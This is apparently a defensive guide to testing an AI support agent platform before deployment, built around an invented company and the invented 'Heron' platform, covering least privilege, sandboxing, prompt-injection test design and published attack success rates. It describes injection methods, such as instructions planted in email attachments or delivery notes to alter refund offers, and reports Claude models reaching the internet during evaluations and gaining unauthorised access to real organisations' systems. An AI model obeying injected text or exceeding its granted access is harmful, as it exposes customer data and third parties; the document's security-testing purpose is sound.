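The right to test matters most for hosted platforms. An adopter can usually attack its own copy of self-hosted software, but an unauthorised test of the vendor's servers may breach the terms of service or the law. The clause should list the accounts and methods testers may use, mention prompt injection explicitly, and forbid attempts to reach other customers' data. It should allow new tests after a major change. If the vendor does nothing about a flaw, the clause should let the adopter report it to a CNA and eventually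 publish it.

These promises offer little protection if the vendor faces no penalty for breaking them. The adopter should at least be able to end the contract, recover prepaid fees and have its data and credentials deleted. UL Solutions limits its liability to the fees the customer paid, and an agent vendor may want a similar limit. For an adopter paying a few hundred dollars a month, that would cover little of the cost of a leaked payroll, so an adopter that cannot negotiate a higher limit has another reason to keep the payroll away from the agent.

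Small customers often have to accept the vendor's standard terms, but they can still ask for a separate test account and the latest independent test report, and compare vendors by their replies. Volunteers who publish a free platform have no contractual duty to their users. An organisation that depends on such a platform can pay a company for support, or make sure its own engineers could repair a serious flaw if the maintainers did not.

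## Testing a platform before deployment

Suppose a mail-order company compares the records of Heron and Lark, the two invented self-hosted platforms, and picks Heron for hands-on tests. The company receives about 200 support emails a day. It wants an agent to read each message, look up the order in the customer database and draft a reply, which an employee will check and send. The database holds the names, addresses and orders of 40,000 customers, so this use goes beyond the low-risk, non-sensitive tasks that the six national agencies recommend.

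An engineer with two weeks to assess a platform can leave prompt injection tests until late in that time, because the results mean little until the engineer knows what a successful injection could do. Checks of accounts, networks and permissions are also quicker, and a bad enough result from them may end the assessment early.

### A fixed version in an isolated copy

The engineer first records the exact Heron version, the model's full name, the settings file, the standing instructions, and every plugin and MCP server. The test results will apply only to that combination.

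A platform may run a test with a different model or different settings from those the engineer intended. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that some requests that trigger the model's safety classifiers go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In one coding test, the older model served 95% of the requests that received a valid response. The card also corrects an error in earlier tests by the security company Gray Swan. Some runs labelled "without thinking" had let the model reason before answering, because a default had changed and nobody had set the option explicitly. Engineers should therefore log which model answered each request and which settings it used.

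The tests run on an isolated copy of the planned system. Its database contains invented customers, its mail server delivers nothing outside the test environment, and its passwords work nowhere else. A firewall blocks every outside connection except the one to the model's provider. These precautions are necessary even when no one intends harm. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) reports that Claude models reached the internet during security evaluations and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

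Some of the invented customers have unusual names that appear nowhere else. If one of these names turns up in a draft, log or outgoing request, the engineer knows the agent has leaked that record.

### Tools, credentials and trust boundaries

Next, the engineer lists the agent's tools and logs in with the agent's credentials to see what those credentials can access. This is more reliable than reading the settings page, since an old database account may have permissions that nobody remembers granting.

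| Tool | What the agent can reach at first | What the task needs |
|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Five years of mail in every folder | New messages in the support folder |
| Query the database | Every table, with permission to change data | One customer's orders, read-only |
| Write a reply | Drafting and sending | Drafting |
| Fetch a web page | Any address, including internal services | Nothing |
| Memory | Notes from every customer's conversations | Nothing |

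The engineer switches off web access and memory, and gives the agent new accounts with only the permissions in the last column.

The engineer then draws the route from a stranger's email to each possible action and marks every trust boundary along it. Nothing can reliably remove injected instructions when the email enters the prompt, so the useful checks come later, when the model requests a database query and when a draft is about to leave the company. For each check, the engineer records whether ordinary code enforces it. A prompt instruction to look up only the sender's orders does not count as enforcement, because an injection can override it.

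In Heron's original set-up, the model has a tool for running database queries that it writes itself. The engineer replaces this tool with a function that returns the orders for the current support ticket. The function takes the customer number from the ticket once the customer has logged in to the shop or an employee has confirmed who they are, and the model cannot change that number. A sender's email address would not be a safe alternative because anyone can forge one. With the new function, a successful injection can expose at most one customer's orders instead of 40,000 customers' records.

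### Vulnerable components and reachable code

The engineer generates a software bill of materials (SBOM) from the running copy and scans it for known vulnerabilities. The scanner should also inspect compiled libraries inside the packages, because a scanner that reads only Python package names could miss vulnerabilities in those libraries. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (2026) identified 39 popular Python packages whose latest releases contained vulnerable compiled libraries. Together, these packages had more than 47 million downloads a month.

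A scan like this usually produces more alerts than one engineer can investigate. Reachability analysis can reduce the number by checking whether the application can ever run the vulnerable function. A tool maps which functions call which others, producing a call graph, and follows the calls from the points where the program starts or receives requests. If a chain of calls leads to the vulnerable function, it is reachable.

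*A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) tested reachability analysis, which checks whether an application can reach the vulnerable code, on 12 popular Go projects. Of 121 reported vulnerabilities, the analysis kept only 31. The method needs to know which function contains each flaw, which the Go vulnerability database records but most other advisories do not. The count of 31 also depends on the tool being accurate. *VEX-Bench* (2026) compared two reachability tools with expert judgements on 30 Go cases and found that many false alarms remained. In 70% of those false alarms, the experts had concluded that the application could not reach the vulnerable code.

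Even reachable code may not be exploitable. *SCARVA* (2026) gives the example of MongoDB, a database that contains vulnerable code from the compression library Brotli. MongoDB can reach the code, but its default configuration never selects it. An adopter using that configuration could reasonably postpone the repair, as long as someone rechecks the setting after each upgrade.

A wrong "not reachable" verdict is more dangerous, because it gives the engineer a reason to stop looking. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026), in *When Static Reachability Says No*, tested such verdicts by running two Python programs and recording which functions ran. In asciinema, which records terminal sessions, the call graph marked 123 functions as unreachable, but 113 of them ran. In Sublist3r, 19 of 24 ran. All five security findings marked "not reachable" were in functions that ran.

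The researchers chose these two programs partly because an earlier, hand-made call graph disagreed with the automatic one, so the programs are not typical. Many of the errors in Sublist3r occurred because the program starts search engines from a list instead of calling each one by name, and the analysis missed the connection. This is relevant to agents because their frameworks work in a similar way when they keep a list of tools and run whichever one the model selects.

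Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski use a third verdict, "unknown", for places where the call graph looks incomplete. Their rule for assigning it recovered about half of the wrong verdicts in asciinema but none of the five security findings. The Heron engineer therefore treats "unknown" as reachable and doesn't rely on "not reachable" alone for a serious flaw. Where a fixed version exists, installing it is usually quicker than working out whether the flaw is reachable. Reachability is most useful for deciding what to fix first, or whether a flaw without a fix rules out the platform.

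### Network access and logins

The engineer tries to connect to every port on the Heron server from a machine outside the company's network, and none should respond. Most of the attacks on Langflow needed only a server that outsiders could reach, so if the engineer found an exposed administration page, the assessment would stop until someone blocked outside access to it.

Testing logins is worth extra time because 35% of Heron's advisories concerned missing permission checks. The engineer creates accounts for two support employees and an administrator, then repeats each kind of request without a login, with an ordinary account and with the wrong employee's account. The engineer finds that one employee can open another's conversation by changing the number in the web address.

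The engineer reports this privately to Heron's maintainers. Until they fix it, the company can limit the platform to people who are allowed to see all support conversations. A team that also handles staff complaints or medical claims would need a separate installation.

### Limits that hold when the model misbehaves

The model will usually behave well in a short test, so waiting for it to attempt something forbidden is a slow way to test its limits. The engineer temporarily replaces the model with a small script that sends Heron the tool calls a hostile model might make. This tests the permissions, the approval step and the sandbox directly. The results are repeatable because ordinary code allows or refuses each call.

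| Tool call from the script | Required result |
|---|---|
| Look up a customer other than the one on the ticket | Refused |
| Change an order | Refused by Heron and by the database |
| Send a draft without approval | Refused |
| Change a draft after an employee has approved it | A new approval is necessary |
| Open a file outside the sandbox | Refused |
| Run a command while the sandbox is unavailable | Refused |

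The second row requires two refusals so that a single mistake in Heron cannot give the agent permission to alter orders. The last row checks for CrewAI's problem of falling back to a weaker sandbox when the intended one was missing.

The approval screen also needs testing with people. It must show the actual recipient, the complete message and any attachments. If nobody responds, Heron should leave the draft unsent. The engineer also counts how often the agent asks for approval, a rate that *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes as a measure of usability and exposure. At 200 drafts a day, employees may start approving without reading, so the company limits each person to 50.

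### Logs, shutdown and updates

To test the logs, the engineer has the agent process ten tickets, then asks a colleague to work out from the logs alone which customers' data the agent read and who approved each reply. The colleague should also be able to find the calls that Heron refused. If this takes all day, the company could not investigate a real incident involving several thousand tickets.

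The engineer then stops Heron in the middle of a task and checks that no scheduled or background job continues. Next, the engineer revokes the database password while the agent is running and tries another lookup. An existing database connection may stay open after the password is revoked. If it does, the company needs to close it too. An employee who did not set up the platform should repeat both steps from written instructions, because the engineer may be on holiday when the steps are needed.

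To test the update path, the engineer installs an older version of Heron, upgrades it, and compares the settings before and after. The engineer then reruns the script's calls, in case the new version has changed a default. Finally, the engineer rolls back to the older version. If it cannot read stored data that the upgrade changed, the company will need a backup before every update.

### Designing a prompt-injection test

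With these limits in place, the engineer can test how often text in an email makes the agent do something harmful. The test set starts with 60 ordinary support messages, including some that are angry or confused and several with attachments. The engineer then makes copies with instructions injected in the places a stranger could write to, such as the subject line, an attachment or the delivery note on an order. The delivery note is easy to forget because it reaches the agent through the company's own database.

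Some injected instructions should be designed to make the agent use a tool it doesn't need for the task, and others to change something it was going to do anyway, such as the amount in a refund offer. *MetaPI* (2026) found that the second kind applied to fewer tasks but succeeded more often. A test set with only the first kind would probably make the agent look safer than it is.

The engineer has to define a successful attack before the test begins. For this agent, an attack succeeds if a planted customer's details appear outside that customer's ticket, if the agent attempts a forbidden call, or if a draft contains a false promise the attacker asked for. A program can check the first two, and a person reads the drafts to check the third. An attempted call counts against the model even if Heron refuses it, but the engineer records refused and completed actions separately, because refused actions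 show how well the model resists and completed ones show what the attacker would gain.

Definitions like these can change a published rate considerably. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run by Gray Swan, which usually counted an attack as successful only if the agent performed the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro performed the action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also met the conditions on the answer, so the official attack success rate was 8.5%. A company assessing a platform would want to count both halves, because an action such as leaking customer data does harm even if the agent's answer reveals it.

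Each attack needs several trials. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same models that had fallen for them, many failed.

A fixed list of attacks is a useful start, but real attackers change their approach after a failure. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that AgentDojo, a widely used set of 97 agent tasks and 629 security cases, comes only with fixed attacks, which existing defences quickly beat. The engineer should therefore ask somebody else to attack the agent, see what it does and adapt the next attempt. This takes skill and several days. If the company can't arrange such a test, it should assume that a determined attacker would do better than its fixed list.

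An agent that discards every email would resist all injections but fail to do its job. *AutoDojo* (2026) therefore reports "clean utility", the share of attack-free runs in which the agent completes the user's task, alongside the attack success rate. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also measures how often the agent completes the task under attack. An agent that detects an injection and then abandons the customer's question fails by that measure. *MetaPI* found no existing defence that was both highly useful and highly secure against adaptive attacks. The Heron engineer runs the 60 ordinary messages with each defence on and off, and counts how many drafts an employee could send unchanged.

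### What no successes in 300 trials means

Suppose none of 300 independent trials succeeds. If each has probability *p* of success, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is 0.00994. The upper bound on the success rate is therefore about 1% with 95% confidence. When there are no successes, dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates this bound, giving about 10% for 30 trials and about 0.1% for 3,000. A single success in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%.

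A 1% attack success rate is still a concern for a public mailbox, because an attacker can easily send 100 emails, which gives about a 63% chance of at least one success.

Both calculations assume independent trials, but trials in agent tests often aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks succeeded against this Anthropic model 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% within ten and 99% within 100. Some situations were evidently much harder to attack than others, and repeated attempts at the hard ones kept failing.

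Test sets can also contain the same attack many times in slightly different words. Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a larger collection of successful attacks may hide such repetition. In the Gray Swan competition, one participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

Dependence between trials has two opposite effects on the Heron result. An attacker who repeats one failed approach 100 times may succeed less often than the 63% suggests. But if the engineer's 300 trials consist of 30 attacks with ten trials each, and each attack either nearly always works or nearly always fails, the test has effectively examined only 30 cases. The upper bound is then closer to 10% of attacks than 1%. Attackers also don't choose attacks at random, and will keep using one that works. The engineer should report the number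 of distinct attacks and the results for each situation, not just one average.

### Published results from 2025 and 2026

Public tests can save an adopter some work when choosing a model. The competition described by Dziemian and colleagues drew 464 participants, who made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. No model resisted every attempt. The other results in the table come from the Fable 5.1 system card. Gray Swan supplied the benchmark and the automated attackers used in the coding tests, and Anthropic developed the browser test. "Probes" are an extra safeguard that inspects tool results for injected instructions.

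| Test | Model and safeguards | Successful attempts | Effect of repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public competition | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | Succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios |
| Public competition | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | Succeeded in all 37 scenarios |
| Gray Swan benchmark | Claude Fable 5.1, no probes | 0.1% | 1.0% after 15 attempts |
| Coding, earlier attacker | Claude Opus 5, no probes | 2.68% | Succeeded in 27 of 40 scenarios |
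| Coding, stronger attacker | Claude Opus 5, no probes | 90.93% | Succeeded in all 40 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Claude Opus 5, with probes | 18.21% | Succeeded in all 40 scenarios |
| Browser | Claude Fable 5.1, with probes and a check on tool calls | 0% | Succeeded in none of 110 scenarios |

On the Gray Swan benchmark, the strongest model not made by Anthropic, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. These differences are large enough to affect an adopter's choice of model. Anthropic has an interest in the comparison, but Gray Swan ran it, and the card omits models that earlier competitions had targeted, whose scores would have looked unfairly bad.

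The coding results show why an assessment should not rely on any single figure. The success rate against the same model, Opus 5, rose from under 3% to over 90% when Gray Swan trained the attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* had earlier reported no successes against the model in 129 browser scenarios. Both results can be correct, because they concern different attackers, tasks and safeguards. Similarly, VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt.

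Some test conditions are harsher than real life. The competitors could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, and the automated coding attackers trained on the scenarios they later attacked. A stranger writing to the mail-order company would know less and might attract attention after a few dozen odd messages. Both Anthropic and Dziemian et al. caution against treating the rates as forecasts for real deployments.

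In other respects the tests are too easy. The competition gave attackers only one turn with the agent, while a customer can exchange emails with a support agent for weeks. Chu surveyed 116 papers up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that persist from one session to another, for example through memory. This is one reason the Heron engineer switched memory off. The security vendor PromptArmor uses longer business tasks in *FrontierBreach*, which it presents as the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor benefits from alarming results, but a clean score on one benchmark still may not carry over to another.

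None of these tests included Heron, its lookup function or the company's approval screen. Anthropic runs probes as a safeguard in many of its own products, but a company that connects the same model to Heron should not assume that it gets them too. The engineer can use the published figures to choose a model, but needs the permission tests to find out how much damage that model could do in this installation.

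### Deploy, limit or refuse

To decide from these findings whether to deploy the agent, the company can start by assuming that an injection will eventually succeed and asking what the attacker could then do. If the worst outcome is tolerable, the company can deploy the agent. If it is tolerable only with certain restrictions, the company should make them conditions of deployment. If no restriction outside the model prevents an unacceptable outcome, the company should not deploy the agent, no matter how low the injections' success rate was in testing.

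In the invented case, fixed attacks failed in all 300 trials, but an adaptive tester succeeded in six of 100. All six successes produced misleading drafts, such as an offer of a refund the customer was not entitled to. None exposed another customer's data, because the lookup function blocked access to it. With the original database tool, the same six attacks might have exposed the whole customer list, and the right decision would have been not to deploy the platform.

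The company decides to deploy with limits and writes down why.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Approved system | The tested Heron version, model and settings |
| Reasons | Code outside the model restricts each lookup to one customer, and employees send all replies |
| Limits | No web access or memory; support staff only; no access from the internet |
| Remaining risk | An employee may send a misleading draft |
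| Safeguard for that risk | Refund offers need a second employee's approval |
| Person responsible | Head of customer support |
| Next full review | In six months |

Writing down the reasons for a decision lets people notice when it no longer holds. If somebody later proposes that the agent send simple replies by itself, they can see from the record that human approval was one of the two main reasons for accepting the risk.

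Some events should reopen the decision before the six months are over, though they don't all require a full assessment.

| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model or model settings | The injection and usefulness tests |
| New tool or wider permissions | The list of reachable systems, the diagram, the scripted calls and the related injection tests |
| New advisory | The check of whether the flaw affects this installation, then the relevant tests after the upgrade |
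| Changed default | The comparison of settings and the scripted calls |

A new model is worth testing even if the vendor reports an improvement. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection evaluation the company reported. But in separate misuse tests, it refused malicious requests less often than the other models Anthropic evaluated. An adopter that looked only at the injection results would miss the lower refusal rate.

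Advisories need a quicker process, because Heron publishes one about every three days. The company can settle most advisories within minutes as part of its routine for following new flaws. The decision itself needs review only if a flaw weakens one of the limits in the record or the company cannot install the fix in time.

### What small adopters can afford

Two weeks of an engineer's time may cost more than the agent saves a small business in a year. Adaptive testing is especially hard to justify, since it needs an unusual skill and its results may become outdated when the model changes. A shop with three employees cannot do all this, and will probably do nothing if advised to do it all.

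The objection is much stronger against the statistical tests than against the rest. Most of the protection in the Heron case came from narrower accounts, the restricted lookup and human approval. Restricting accounts also reduces the testing needed. An agent that reads only public product pages and drafts answers needs little more than a check of its login and a reliable off switch.

A small adopter could probably do the following in a day or two.

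1. Install the latest fixed version, write down its settings, and run a free vulnerability scanner.
2. Give the agent new accounts with the fewest permissions that allow it to work, then log in with those accounts to see what they can reach.
3. Keep the server off the public internet and require a login.
4. Let the agent prepare messages and changes, but have a person approve them outside the agent's control.
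5. Try a few forbidden actions with the agent's accounts, such as opening another customer's record or sending a message.
6. Stop the agent, revoke its passwords and confirm that it can no longer reach anything.
7. Write one page with the decision, the limits and the events that would reopen it.

This list leaves out prompt-injection trials. If ten homemade attacks all failed, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate would still be about 26%, even if the trials were independent, and the result might give the owner false confidence. It is cheaper to choose a model with good published results and assume that some injections will still work. Several small businesses with the same platform and settings could also share the cost of a proper test, but each would still have to check its own accounts.

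A business that cannot manage even these seven steps should keep the agent away from customer data, though it could still use the agent with a test account and public information. With a hosted product, the provider would install updates and protect the server, but someone in the business would still have to decide which accounts to connect and know how to disconnect them.
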